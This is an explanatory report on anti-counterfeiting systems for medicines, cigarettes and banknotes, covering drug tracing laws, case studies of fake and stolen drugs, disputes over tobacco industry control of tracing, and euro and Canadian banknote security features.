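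The underlying difficulty is that a small pharmacy pays for software, scanners and staff time while most of the benefit goes to others. If a wholesaler sells a fake, better records help investigators, patients and the manufacturer, but do little for the pharmacist who bought the equipment and may never handle a fake.

### A handful of warning letters

FDA has continued to enforce the older duties, though rarely. Its main tool has been the warning letter, which carries no fine but can lead to seizure or a court injunction if a firm does not correct its violations. Wholesalers have received three under the Act in almost twelve years. The first letter under the Act went to McKesson in February 2019. In 2016, three Michigan pharmacies had received illegitimate products from the company, including an oxycodone bottle with a broken seal and none of the opioid inside (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Warns McKesson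 for Distributing Illegitimate Products*). Safe Chain Solutions received the second in 2023 for distributing counterfeits, and Sterling Distributors received the third in June 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA warns Sterling Distributors for multiple DSCSA violations*).

State regulators can act too. Arkansas suspended Sterling's licence to sell medical gases in the state after the company failed to answer a subpoena.

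The first warning letter to a dispenser went to a medical spa in Texas in April 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. FDA Issues First Drug Supply Chain Security Act Warning Letter* (2026). FDA's *Pure Indulgence Aesthetics* (2026) reports that inspectors compared the spa's records and found it had given patients far more Botox than it had bought from the manufacturer. They also found an unlabelled vial in the rubbish, and a laboratory found that it contained botulinum toxin, the active ingredient of Botox.

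Serial numbers played little part in uncovering these cases. In the Sterling case, a patient returned a product that looked wrong, and the manufacturer identified it as counterfeit from photographs. Electronic tracing was not in force for most of this period, so the letters are not evidence against it. But they suggest that the duties FDA could enforce without new technology mattered a good deal, especially the duty to buy only from authorised sellers.

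### Scanning in order to be paid

Turkey moved much faster. A 2008 health ministry regulation required serial numbers on medicine packs, and manufacturers and pharmacies began reporting to a central tracing system, the İlaç Takip Sistemi, in 2010. Wholesalers joined in 2012. The state had a financial reason to hurry. Its Social Security Institution pays for most prescription medicines, and pharmacies used to claim the money with a coupon cut from the box, which made it possible to claim for packs that no patient had received. Under the new system, the institution pays only if the pharmacy has reported the sale of that pack, and each pack's number can be used only once.

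One such project failed in China. The drug regulator introduced an electronic code for high-risk medicines such as narcotics in the 2000s and extended it to others over the following years. In 2014 the e-commerce group Alibaba took control of the company that ran the database. Pharmacy chains objected to the cost of scanning and to giving their sales data to a company with its own interest in selling medicines online. One chain, Yangtianhe, sued the regulator in January 2016, and the regulator suspended the code in February.

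The replacement began with a revised drug law in 2019, which made the companies that hold medicines' licences responsible for tracing and let them choose their own platform. Since July 2025, pharmacies have had to scan the code on a pack before the state insurance fund will pay for it, and the scanning requirement has also covered hospitals and clinics since January 2026. The insurer was partly concerned about people reselling medicines that the fund had already paid for.

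In both countries the payer wanted the scan for its own purposes, and pharmacists lost money if they skipped it, which partly explains Turkey's speed. Turkey also had one dominant payer and a central database, so a single agency could see at once whether a pharmacy had scanned a pack and refuse payment if it hadn't. American pharmacies bill many insurers, and the Act doesn't require them to scan packs at the counter, so insurers have no mandatory scan to tie payment to.

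Payment works as an incentive only for packs that an insurer pays for. Patients usually pay for cosmetic Botox themselves, so a rule like Turkey's would probably not have covered the Texas spa.

Turkey took two to four years from regulation to a system that covered the whole chain. China took about six from its 2019 law, or nearly two decades from its first codes. The United States took twelve years to reach its large firms and will need at least fourteen to reach the small ones. Europe took about as long as that to go from its 2011 directive to 90% of packs being scanned out at the counter. The European figure measures actual scanning, while the others end when the duties took effect, so near-complete use may have come later in those countries.

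## How did sellers of fake medicines adapt?

While regulators were building these systems, sellers of fake medicines found ways round the checks already in place. Some stole genuine packs or refilled them. Others forged the documents recording a pack's history, copied serial numbers from genuine packs, or sold to the public through websites, where nobody scans the packs. Most frauds combine these methods. For example, the gang that stole cancer drugs from Italian hospitals needed false invoices to sell them, and American dealers in used HIV medicines sold some bottles with the wrong pills inside.

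Investigators uncovered the Italian thefts in 2014, five years before European pharmacists began scanning packs, and the HIV fraud ended in 2021, before American firms had to exchange serial numbers electronically. Those two cases therefore show how people got round licences and paper records. Only the fake Ozempic pens of 2023 had to get past a working database of serial numbers. All three schemes were eventually discovered, so they probably make detection look more effective than it is.

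### Stolen cancer drugs

In March 2014 a German firm that buys medicines in other EU countries inspected a delivery of Herceptin, a breast cancer drug, from a British wholesaler. The batch numbers on the vials did not match those on the boxes. Some vials contained liquid, although Herceptin comes as a powder, and some looked as if they had been opened and resealed. The firm raised the alarm on 31 March. Roche, which makes Herceptin, and AIFA, Italy's medicines agency, heard the same day.

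AIFA could help quickly because it already had a list of stolen medicines. Thieves had been raiding Italian hospitals up to three times a week, and in 2013 the agency and the drug industry had set up a shared database of stolen medicines and their batch numbers. According to *Operation Volcano*, a white paper by AIFA and four other national regulators, a batch number from the German delivery matched a theft from a lorry in Italy.

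The paperwork for the stolen packs looked normal. Unlicensed "wholesalers" in Hungary, Latvia, Cyprus and elsewhere invoiced licensed Italian firms for them, although the packs had probably never left Italy. The Italian firms then exported them. A British buyer who asked for its supplier's licence would have seen a genuine one, and EU guidelines did not require it to check the supplier's own suppliers. The Italian firms should have noticed that their suppliers had no licence. Some of them were accomplices, according to the Council of Europe's *MEDICRIME vs Volcano* (2019), a study by regulators and prosecutors.

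The regulators estimated that the scheme had run for at least three years. The European Medicines Agency's notice *Stolen vials of medicine in Italy* reported that it involved small quantities of more than 80 medicines. The Council of Europe study later counted more than 100 medicines, 17 countries and over 3,000 transactions. The agency had no reports of harm to patients, but no authority had officially measured the harm, and a patient whose cancer drug was too weak might never have known.

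Investigators could not trust what they called the "paperwork facade", so they looked for packs that should not have been on the market. Italian hospitals may not export or resell the medicines that manufacturers sell directly to them. Manufacturers confirmed which medicines they sold this way, and AIFA published a list of 24. Any of these found at a wholesaler was suspect, whatever its invoice showed.

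Police arrested more than 80 people, and hospital thefts stopped from June 2014 until at least the end of 2015. But Italy had no specific offence for this trade, so prosecutors brought charges for ordinary crimes such as theft and laundering. The wholesalers and pharmacists involved mostly faced fines or short licence suspensions. Malta revoked one firm's licence, but the longest suspension AIFA listed was three months, which a firm that had profited for three years could probably absorb.

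### Used HIV medicines

In August 2020 a customer told a pharmacy in Brawley, California, that a bottle of the HIV medicine Biktarvy contained Tylenol, a common painkiller. The pharmacy reported this to the manufacturer, Gilead, according to BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, the Maryland wholesaler that later received one of FDA's three warning letters.

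Suppliers had bought many such bottles from HIV patients, some of whom were homeless or addicted, and resold them with forged papers, according to Axios' *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication* (2022). The papers showed an ordinary series of sales, from an authorised distributor down to the wholesaler.

Gilead could tell that some of these histories were false without seeing the bottles. It sells only to authorised distributors, so any history that began with a sale to another company had to be false, as Gilead Sciences (2021) explained in a court declaration. A pharmacist with the list of distributors could have made the same check. Other forgeries were harder to detect. A pharmacy in Texas had papers that led back to AmerisourceBergen, an authorised distributor, so the pharmacist could have discovered the forgery only by asking AmerisourceBergen. Gilead alleged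 that one wholesaler, Scripts, sold 54,000 bottles, all with forged histories, according to IPWatchdog's *Gilead Wins Injunction in Counterfeit HIV Meds Case* (2023).

Pharmacies told Safe Chain at least a dozen times that bottles contained the wrong drug, according to the US Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*, which summarises the trial evidence. One patient took an antipsychotic, thinking it was his HIV medicine, and lost consciousness for 24 hours. On 14 August 2020 one of the owners, Charles Boyd, texted his brother and co-owner Patrick that a patient had opened a sealed bottle and found a different medicine, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. The company's compliance director also warned the brothers repeatedly, but they kept buying from the same black-market suppliers until September 2021. Altogether they bought more than 28,000 bottles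 for over $92.8 million, or about $3,300 each.

The tracing law did little to shorten those 13 months. It leaves each firm to keep its own records. Safe Chain repeatedly refused to identify its supplier or hand over the bottle's history, according to a report in The Hospitalist, so tracing stopped at that firm. Its owners also failed to report many of the incidents to FDA.

The penalties were far heavier than in Italy but took longer. A jury convicted the brothers in October 2025 of offences that included conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation. In March 2026, five and a half years after the first complaints, a judge sentenced them to 18 and 20 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*. The judge ordered them to forfeit $21.85 million. A third co-owner received 97 months, and one of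 their suppliers had received 15 years in 2023. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, an American campaign group, lists the brothers' case as under appeal.

Gilead's own lawsuit, begun in July 2021, grew to cover about 140 companies and individuals. Safe Chain settled for $2.7 million in February 2024. In November 2026 a New York court granted Gilead a $69 million judgment against eight people and 18 shell companies that had not defended themselves (Brachmann, *Gilead Wins $69 Million Damages, Permanent Injunction Against Defaulting Defendants*, 2026). Gilead may have difficulty collecting from the shell companies.

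### Copied serial numbers

The fake Ozempic pens that turned up in Europe in October 2023 carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs, according to EMA. The packaging was genuine, and only the pens were fake. The British regulator, MHRA (2023), traced pens to two UK wholesalers, which had bought them from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany. A wholesaler who looked only at the box would have had little reason to suspect them.

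Asking the manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, whether it had issued the serial numbers would not have helped either, because it had. The scan exposed the fakes because the numbers were inactive, which normally means someone has already decommissioned the genuine pack.

A laboratory then found that the pens contained insulin glulisine, a fast-acting insulin, instead of semaglutide, Ozempic's active ingredient, according to *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*, a notice from EDQM, the European body that coordinates official medicines laboratories. Someone without diabetes who injected it to lose weight could have suffered a dangerous fall in blood sugar. The laboratory published its analysis on 22 November, five weeks after the European alert, so the analysis could explain the danger but came too late to replace the scan as a first warning.

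It is unclear how long the pens had been in circulation before anyone scanned them, but regulators then responded quickly. Germany's federal regulator had taken over coordination of the case by 11 October, and the European alert followed on 18 October. The MHRA recalled and accounted for every pen in the UK, and regulators found no evidence that a legal pharmacy had dispensed one. The German regulator could not rule out that more pens were still in the distribution chain.

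The only sanctions announced with the alert were statements by German and Austrian regulators that the wholesalers concerned had not complied with good distribution practice, the EU's rules for handling medicines. Police were still investigating.

A counterfeit Ozempic pen had also appeared in the United States earlier that year, according to Euronews' *Fake Ozempic pens identified in European countries, EU regulators warn* (2023). American pharmacists had no database of used serial numbers to check, so a good copy would have passed as genuine.

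### Which checks would have worked?

The table applies three checks to each fraud. Some answers come from the cases, and the others are inferences from how the systems work, including what a European-style database would have shown for packs that were never checked against one.

| Fraud | Did the manufacturer issue the number? | Is the number still active? | Does the product look right? |
|---|---|---|---|
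| Herceptin stolen in Italy | Yes | Yes, unless the manufacturer had reported it stolen or a hospital had scanned it out | No, the vials did not match the boxes |
| HIV medicines bought back from patients | Yes | No, provided that the first pharmacy had scanned it out | Sometimes, since some bottles were dirty and others still sealed |
| Fake Ozempic pens | Yes | No | The box did, the pen did not |

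American law provides for checking whether the manufacturer issued a pack's number, but that check would have caught none of these fakes. Checking whether the number is still active works much better, but only if the genuine pack has already been scanned. In 2023, European pharmacists were skipping that scan for about a quarter of packs.

Theft is harder for a database to detect. The EU regulation requires companies to deactivate the numbers of stolen packs if they know those numbers. But the system does not record where packs are, so a manufacturer may not know which ones were in a lorry or a hospital storeroom.

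A documented sales history shows who has owned a pack, which a serial number does not. But the firms in the chain write that history, so it is reliable only if they are honest, just as a signed record on a photograph is reliable only if the signer keeps control of the key. Evidence from outside the chain exposed the forged histories. It came from a patient who opened a bottle, Gilead's list of its real distributors, and AIFA's list of stolen batches. A pharmacy that had only collected the required documents would have had a complete file on a stolen or refilled pack.

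### Sales where nobody scans

Shortly before the Ozempic alert, Novo Nordisk warned of a surge in online offers of fake Ozempic and Wegovy, the same drug sold for obesity, according to *European regulator warns EU, UK about fake Ozempic pens*, a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. Pharmacists don't scan medicines that illegal websites send to buyers. The European Commission found that authorities also have trouble monitoring these sales because the shipments are small.

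The online trade in fake medicines has causes besides pharmacy scanning, so it isn't good evidence that scanning pushed fakes out of pharmacies and onto websites. Ozempic was scarce, and many people wanted it to lose weight. No legal generic version existed, and nobody could legally buy it without a prescription, as the Finnish regulator Fimea pointed out in *European Medicines Agency warns about falsified Ozempic products*. These buyers had reason to look elsewhere whether or not pharmacies scanned medicines.

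Other products sold online were unapproved and never stocked by pharmacies, so scanning cannot have displaced the trade in them. For example, in July 2026 an American judge sentenced the owner of a company selling peptides (short chains of amino acids, such as semaglutide) to nearly six years in prison. The business had deceived customers and sold products adulterated with steroids, according to CBS News' *In the unbridled online marketplace for peptides, one vendor is sentenced*.

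There are no reliable counts from before 2019, so the best evidence of displacement is the Herceptin case, which concerns movement between countries. Hospital thefts in Italy stopped once police had closed the gang's outlets, which suggests that the thieves had been stealing for those buyers. In 2018 investigators found schemes with the same features in other EU countries, and the Council of Europe study concluded that the criminals had moved there. The resemblance is fairly persuasive, although other gangs could have had the same idea. These criminals were still selling through licensed wholesalers, so the case is not evidence that they moved online.

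The directive that introduced the safety features on packs also introduced the EU's main tool against illegal websites, a logo that every registered online seller of medicines must display. The logo includes the flag of the country where the seller is registered. EU countries had until July 2015 to put it into effect. Anyone can copy the image onto a website, so shoppers have to click on it to check that the national register lists the seller. EMA's *Buying medicines online* advises them to abandon the purchase if it does not.

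Like a serial number, the logo is therefore useful only if it can be checked against a live list. But a pharmacist has a scanner, training and a legal duty to check, while a shopper has to know that the logo exists, look for it and click on it. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Public needs to understand the risks of purchasing medicines online* raised this objection early on and added that the scheme did little about black-market sites, citing an Interpol operation that had shut down 11,863 websites.

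Nine years after the logo came in, many shoppers still seemed unable to tell legal sellers from illegal ones. *Six out of ten illegal online ads for medicines are not recognized* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports on CAPSULE, a project by the Italian research centre Transcrime with AIFA. Consumers correctly classed only 53% of online medicine adverts as legal or illegal, about what they would have got by guessing at random, and failed to recognise six in ten of the illegal ones. The test covered adverts, so it is only indirect evidence about the logo.

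The logo gave careful buyers a reliable way to check a seller. Registered sellers also take part in the scanning system, so their customers get the same protection as people who visit a pharmacy. The logo's effect on illegal sales is unknown. In 2024 the European Commission still wrote of the need to "unlock the full potential" of the logo, and gave no figure for how many shoppers used it. Better publicity might help people who end up on an illegal site by mistake, but it would do little for those who want a prescription medicine without a prescription, because registered sellers will refuse them.

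## What did cigarette tracing show about who should run the system?

Drug makers lose sales and reputation when fakes of their products reach patients, so the EU had some reason to let them help run its medicine databases. Cigarette makers had a less clear reason to fight the illegal trade, because for years much of it consisted of their own genuine cigarettes, which distributors had already paid them for. Governments therefore argued as much about who should trace cigarettes as about how, and in 2012 they adopted a treaty that bars the industry from running the system. The case for that rule is strong, but its effect on illegal sales is hard to measure. Legal cigarette sales rose sharply after Kenya hired an outside firm to run a stamp system, but the European Commission found no change in the trend of illicit trade after the EU began tracing in 2019.

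### Genuine cigarettes, unpaid tax

In most European countries tax makes up most of the price of a pack, so a smuggler can profit by selling genuine cigarettes untaxed. Suppose a pack costs €8 in a shop, including €6 of tax. A smuggler who buys the same pack untaxed for €2 can sell it for €5, saving the smoker €3 and making €3 in profit. The manufacturer still receives its usual price.

A cigarette pack from the real factory can still be illegal, so an inspector also needs to know which country the manufacturer made it for and whether anyone paid the duty there. Proof of origin exposes counterfeits but does little against "cheap whites", brands that are made legally in one country but mostly smuggled into others for sale.

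In the 1990s the big tobacco companies' own brands dominated the illegal trade. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) cites an estimate that a third of the world's exported cigarettes ended up on the illicit market. The EU sued several manufacturers in New York in 2000. Philip Morris International settled in 2004 for $1.25 billion over 12 years, and Japan Tobacco International, British American Tobacco (BAT) and Imperial Tobacco had signed similar agreements by 2010. The companies had to put trackable codes on their products and pay extra when authorities seized large quantities of their genuine cigarettes. From 2006 to 2012 these extra payments covered only 0.08% of the excise duty that governments lost, although the companies' own products made up at least 74% of illicit cigarettes.

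### Codentify

Philip Morris International applied for a patent on its code system, Codentify, three months after it settled. Equipment on the production line printed two codes on each pack. One recorded details such as the line and time of production, and the other was a 12-character string that the software derived from the first with an encrypted digital signature. Codentify did not link either code to a physical feature such as a hologram or special ink, so a counterfeiter who copied a valid code had everything the check relied on.

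In late 2010, while governments were negotiating the treaty, Philip Morris licensed Codentify to its three main competitors for free. The four companies then set up an association in Zurich to promote it to governments as a way to verify tax payments. The association's brochure offered "Full Government control" but did not mention that the industry had developed and patented the system. An internal agreement said an "independent reputable organization" would run it, though other documents suggest the companies had already picked candidates for the role.

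In June 2016, three weeks before the EU ratified the treaty, the association announced that it had sold Codentify to a new company, Inexto, reportedly for one Swiss franc. Philip Morris said the system now complied with the treaty. But Inexto's managing director had spent 14 years at Philip Morris, and he and two senior colleagues were among Codentify's inventors. When Gilmore and colleagues pointed out that Philip Morris still held many of the trademarks, Philip Morris replied that it had assigned them all to Inexto, which was responsible for updating the registers.

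Public-health researchers objected mainly to the conflict of interest, because a tax office that used Codentify to count packs would be relying on the taxpayer's own count. Press reports from Argentina described charges alleging that Philip Morris had used Codentify to conceal how many cigarettes it made.

Gilmore and colleagues also argued that Codentify had not worked. The industry said the system was in use in over 100 countries, yet the companies' own products still made up roughly 60% to 70% of illicit cigarettes. The researchers inferred that either the technology was unfit or industry control had made it useless. Those figures can't show whether Codentify worked, because a share can stay high while the total falls, and there was no comparison group. The evidence on lobbying is much better. Gilmore and colleagues are committed critics of the industry, but they relied largely on the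 companies' own emails and on patent and trademark records.

### Dividing the work

The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a treaty under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, came into force in 2018. Article 8 requires each country that joins to set up a tracing system with a unique, secure mark on every pack. The government's duties under the article "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry". The system must also be "controlled by the Party" (the government that joined). *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* reports that Codentify does not meet this requirement.

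The EU's system began in May 2019 with cigarettes and rolling tobacco and has covered all tobacco products since May 2024. The rules divide the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the codes | An independent code issuer | Each national government |
| Printing the codes on packs | The manufacturer, with an independent firm's anti-tampering device on the line | The manufacturer picks the device supplier, which must meet the independence rules |
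| Storing one manufacturer's data | An independent data company, which the manufacturer pays | The manufacturer proposes, the European Commission approves |
| Storing a copy of all the data | A single operator for the whole EU | The European Commission |
| Auditing the data companies | An external auditor, which the manufacturer pays | The manufacturer proposes, the European Commission approves |

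Manufacturers therefore lost control of the codes but still hire the firms that store their data and the auditors who check those firms. The European Commission says the EU's rules meet its obligations under the Protocol. ITSA, the trade association for the tax-stamp industry, disagrees, though its members would gain from a system built around stamps. Several public-health groups have no such stake and make much the same complaint.

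Keeping the industry out also takes continuous work. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026), its staff must check the independence of code issuers, data companies, device suppliers and all their subcontractors, and the system has taken a lot of resources. Gilmore and colleagues had warned against definitions of independence that would require officials to check patent and trademark registers repeatedly. They thought it safer to assume that anything derived from Codentify was still tied to the industry.

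### What manufacturers say

Manufacturers have complained mostly about cost. More than 40% of businesses consulted by the European Commission were concerned about the cost of the labelling, packaging and tracing rules, and makers of products other than cigarettes had to invest heavily to adapt their production lines. But the companies' own figures varied widely, and nobody had verified them independently. Most of these businesses considered the costs of complying with the directive as a whole proportionate. Harpantidis, a Philip Morris International executive, has since praised the EU's tracing system, according to Brussels Signal's *Strict anti-tobacco legislation has backfired, KPMG study indicates* (2025).

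Manufacturers' expertise is a stronger argument for involving them. *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026), by the European Court of Auditors, reports that customs authorities in four countries the auditors visited said manufacturers' specialists were useful for examining machinery and judging whether seized cigarettes were genuine.

But BAT and Imperial must still pay the EU and its member states when authorities seize large quantities of their genuine cigarettes, so a company specialist who declares a seized load counterfeit could be saving their employer money. The auditors report no case of a specialist giving a false verdict, and an EU laboratory can test tobacco independently. But only 16 member states used that laboratory during the audit period, and the authorities complained that it could handle few samples and took too long.

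### Kenya's stamps

Kenya has the clearest before-and-after figures. In 2012 its tax authority invited bids for a system of stamps showing whether duty had been paid. BAT backed a Danish firm, FractureCode, which was offering Codentify, and paid for its tender documents, according to emails that Gilmore and colleagues cite. The authority chose SICPA, a Swiss maker of security products, and the system began in November 2013.

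Legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 49% between 2013 and 2015, and tobacco tax revenue rose by 20%. Resolve to Save Lives (2026), a health organisation, reports a 76% rise in legal sales within three years. Smoking is unlikely to have grown by half in two years, so much of the increase probably came from cigarettes that had previously escaped tax. Oddly, revenue grew much less than sales. If both figures are right and the sales figure counts cigarettes, tax per legal cigarette fell by about a fifth, perhaps because smokers moved to brands with lower tax.

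These figures do not isolate the effect of independent control, because Kenya also replaced paper stamps with digital ones and monitored export cargo electronically when it hired an outside firm, and there was no control group. Tracing in the strict sense may have contributed little. WHO (2021) reports that in 2018 the system did not yet link packs to the cartons and cases that held them, so officials could not have followed a pack by scanning its case. Most of the effect probably came from counting packs at the factory and checking stamps in shops. Kenya also had only two manufacturers and ten licensed importers to supervise in 2018.

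Counterfeiters soon copied the stamps. By 2021 there were concerns that fakes had flooded shops, and that December the tax authority introduced new stamps with stronger security features, according to The Star's *KRA tightens noose on fakes with new generation excise stamps* (2022). This was the fourth revision since 2013.

### How big is the illicit market?

Kenya's tax authority estimated that illicit cigarettes made up about 5% of the market. A later study by the research firm Kantar, which BAT Kenya publicised, found that more than one in three cigarettes sold there were untaxed, according to Business Today's *BAT Kenya Smokes Out Cigarette Smugglers Burning Up KES 9 Billion*. Smuggling from neighbouring countries may have grown between the two estimates, but the tax authority also had an interest in a low figure, which reflected well on its own system, and BAT Kenya had an interest in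 a high one, which supports the industry's usual argument that taxes are too high.

The EU figures differ less in size, but they suggest different trends. The best-known estimate, which the consultancy KPMG produces for Philip Morris, puts the illicit share at 10.3% of cigarettes smoked in 2025, or 41.8 billion, and the lost tax at about €16.7 billion (EU Reporter, 2026). The share had not exceeded 10% since 2014. The European Commission has used a figure of 8.8% for 2023.

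Génération Sans Tabac's *Parallel tobacco markets*, a critique by French anti-smoking campaigners, argues that the true share is significantly lower and that volumes are falling. Part of the dispute is about what counts as illicit. A foreign pack in a Paris bin may have been smuggled or bought legally across the border, and researchers have to use models to separate the two.

The European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU has no reliable independent estimate of the illicit cigarette trade. The European Commission paid for a study in 2020 to design a method but has not produced an estimate since. Only four member states in the auditors' survey had official data of their own. Others still relied on studies funded by the tobacco industry, even after governments had stopped the industry from running the codes.

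This makes the latest evaluation of EU tracing hard to interpret. *ITSA Calls for Reform as EU Reviews Tobacco Traceability System* (Ward) quotes its finding of "no significant change in the post-2019 slope in illicit trade". The European Commission concluded that tracing had probably helped to sustain an earlier decline, but we would expect the same result if tracing had done nothing. We would need a reason to think the decline would otherwise have slowed before preferring the Commission's explanation.

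Authorities have published very little evidence that investigators use the tracing data. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had put an estimated 180 to 200 billion codes on tobacco products. Joossens and Roman (2025), in *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations*, complained that after six years there was no report on whether the codes had helped in any investigation. Their complaint carries some weight because they work for a campaign group that supports tracing. They suggested searching the data for sudden changes in exports, or for shops near a high-tax country's border that order far more than they could sell locally.

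### Factories that never join

A tracing system covers only the companies that take part in it. KPMG estimates that counterfeits rose from 15.3 billion cigarettes in 2024 to 18.3 billion in 2025, when they made up 44% of the illicit total. That total grew by 2.9 billion, so counterfeits account for the whole increase.

Philip Morris has an interest in emphasising counterfeits, since they make it the victim. *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour*, a 2019 paper, put counterfeits at under 5% of the illicit trade. But the European Court of Auditors also found that genuine products had fallen relative to counterfeits in seizures. Authorities dismantled illegal factories in 21 of the 27 EU member states in 2023 and 2024.

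These factories typically last two to four months, and their owners can recover the setup cost within a few weeks. In 2023 Spanish authorities dismantled the largest one found there so far, seizing about three million packs and 31 tonnes of raw tobacco. EU tracing rules do not cover raw tobacco, cigarette paper, filters or production machinery. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed closer monitoring of raw tobacco. The proposal does not cover the other inputs, and the EU had not adopted it by May 2026.

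The growth of illegal factories is weak evidence that tracing pushed smugglers into manufacturing. Producers were also moving from Ukraine into the EU to shorten their supply chains, and high taxes would make hidden factories profitable whether or not legal packs carried codes. Displacement is plausible, because tracing made it riskier to divert genuine cigarettes but no riskier to run a hidden factory. But without independent estimates from before and after 2019, nobody can say how much of the growth it explains.

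### What happens to an unmarked pack

The strongest feature of the cigarette rules is that every legal pack must carry the marks. If a customs officer finds packs without codes on sale in an EU shop, the missing codes are enough to make the sale illegal, so the officer does not have to prove that the packs are fake or that someone evaded duty. The main exception is for travellers who bring in a few packs from outside the EU for personal use. Officers confiscate illicit cigarettes and store them securely until the competent authority allows their destruction. Poland can destroy some quickly, but other countries may have to store them for long periods at high cost.

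An unmarked pack is easy to seize, but it is hard to trace because the database holds no record of it. Investigators have to follow the people, machines and lorries instead, often across borders. The European Court of Auditors examined ten seizures in each of four countries and found that authorities had cooperated with another member state in only 14 of the 40.

Sellers can also get round the presumption by adding a mark. KPMG reported that authorities had found counterfeits with fake tax stamps and working QR codes. Such copying is less risky for counterfeiters under the EU system than it is with medicines, because the system tracks a pack only as far as the shop, as *How can tracking and tracing systems give us a look* explains. Shopkeepers do not decommission packs, so a copied code raises no alert at the till. EU packs also carry security features that are harder to copy than a code,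 but an inspector has to look for them. ITSA wants to combine the stamp and the code in one mark.

The value of independent control is harder to judge than that of the presumption against unmarked packs. Independent control removed an obvious conflict of interest, and Kenya's results show that a government can run such a system without the industry's technology. But no country has compared the same system under independent and industry control. *Global health 2050*, an expert report, argues that large-scale smuggling happens only when the industry actively takes part, which would make independence essential. If hidden factories now supply much of the market, as the recent seizures suggest, independence will matter less than control of raw tobacco and machinery.

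The EU's remaining agreements with BAT and Imperial expire in 2030. The European Court of Auditors found that nobody had assessed whether they worked and asked the European Commission to consider by 2029 whether to renew them.

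## Why are counterfeit banknotes rare?

A banknote is valid if the central bank issued it, whereas a cigarette pack from the real factory can still be illegal. Central banks also design their own notes and can replace a design that forgers have learned to copy, so there has been no dispute over who should control banknote security like the one over cigarette tracing.

Forgeries are rare in the euro area, at 14 for every million genuine notes in 2025. Security features are part of the reason. Banks also check notes by machine, whoever accepts a fake loses the money, and someone has to hand over each fake in person. Counterfeiting can rise quickly when security features fall behind the forgers, as happened in Canada. The rate there reached 470 per million in 2004, and it took seven years to bring it down to 34.

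### Features for people, machines and the central bank

Shoppers and cashiers rely on features they can feel, tilt or hold up to the light. Canada's 2004 notes had a metallic stripe that changes colour, a watermark of the portrait, a thread that shifts from gold to green, and marks on both sides that together form a number when the note is held up to the light, as Moxley, Meubus and Brown explain in *The Canadian Journey* (2010), a history of the series by Bank of Canada staff.

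Sorting machines and cash dispensers read a second set of features. The ECB reports that machines that have passed testing can reliably identify counterfeits and remove them from circulation. Only the central bank's own sensors can read a third, secret set, and central banks publish very little about it. The clearest public description comes from a supplier, Authentix, whose *Banknote Security you can Count on* advertises "Level 3" markers and the sensors that read them.

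A forger can study a banknote's hologram under a microscope and test a fake in a ticket machine. But nobody sells forgers a reader for the note's secret features, so they can't find out in advance whether a copy would pass. The central bank can therefore use these features as a last check for fakes good enough to fool everyone else.

Independent features raise the forger's costs because each one needs different materials and skills. An inkjet printer reproduces the picture, but a watermark is inside the paper, a hologram is foil, and raised print has to stand up from the surface. In *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007), the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) list what professional forgers do, which includes choosing good paper, imitating the fluorescent ink, embossing the note and cutting it with an industrial guillotine. One ring near Toronto used a foil-stamping machine and airbrushes.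 Getting better at any one of these jobs does not help much with the others. (The EU's code of practice for AI-generated content also calls for several kinds of mark.)

Suppose a fake copies three public features well and the fourth badly. A cashier who checks one feature at random will catch it a quarter of the time, and one who checks two will catch it half the time. If a forger tries to pass ten such notes in ten shops, the chance that all ten are accepted is about 6% when cashiers check one feature and about 0.1% when they check two. Real cashiers often check nothing, but the arithmetic supports the usual advice to check two or more features, which the Bank of Canada repeated in *Counterfeit $100 notes discovered* (2008).

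### Counting euro counterfeits

In 2024, 554,000 counterfeits were withdrawn, or 18 per million genuine notes, according to Banque de France's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes continues to be low in 2024* (2025). The count fell to 444,000 in 2025, but one year's fall does not establish a trend. Mitchell's *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse* reports that the count had been climbing since 2021, and the Banque de France describes the numbers just after the pandemic as exceptionally low.

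The €50 note made up 53% of the fakes and the €20 note 27%. These notes are probably valuable enough to make forging them worthwhile and common enough that cashiers do not check them closely. German figures fit this explanation: fakes of the €100 and €200 notes fell noticeably in 2025, and forgers concentrated on simpler copies of mid-value notes, according to osna.fm's *German Central Bank Reports 6% Dip in Counterfeit Euro Currency*. The ECB's breakdown by denomination implies that the fakes had an average face value of about €51 and a total face value of about €23 million.

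Most detected fakes have no security features or very poor imitations of them, yet many had presumably got past at least one person. The sample is biased towards bad fakes, since good ones are likely to circulate for longer before anybody notices them.

The rate of 14 per million is a year's detections divided by the number of genuine notes in circulation. If a fake lasted three months on average before detection, about 3.5 detectable fakes would be circulating per million genuine notes at any moment. Someone who receives ten notes a week would then get one about every 550 years. The three months is a guess, and the count misses fakes that people hoard, throw away or pass around outside the banking system. Even so, the count is probably more complete than any count of fake medicines, because banknotes tend to end up at a bank, where a machine checks them, whereas patients swallow their tablets.

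### Canada's surge

In 1973, Canadian authorities detected more than 950 fakes for every million genuine $50 notes, and for years afterwards shopkeepers were reluctant to take the $50. The Bank of Canada recovered by issuing notes with many colours, which printing presses of the time could not easily reproduce. Colour photocopiers then threatened that defence. From 1989 the bank protected its higher denominations with a foil patch that shifted from gold to green, and the patch worked for about a decade.

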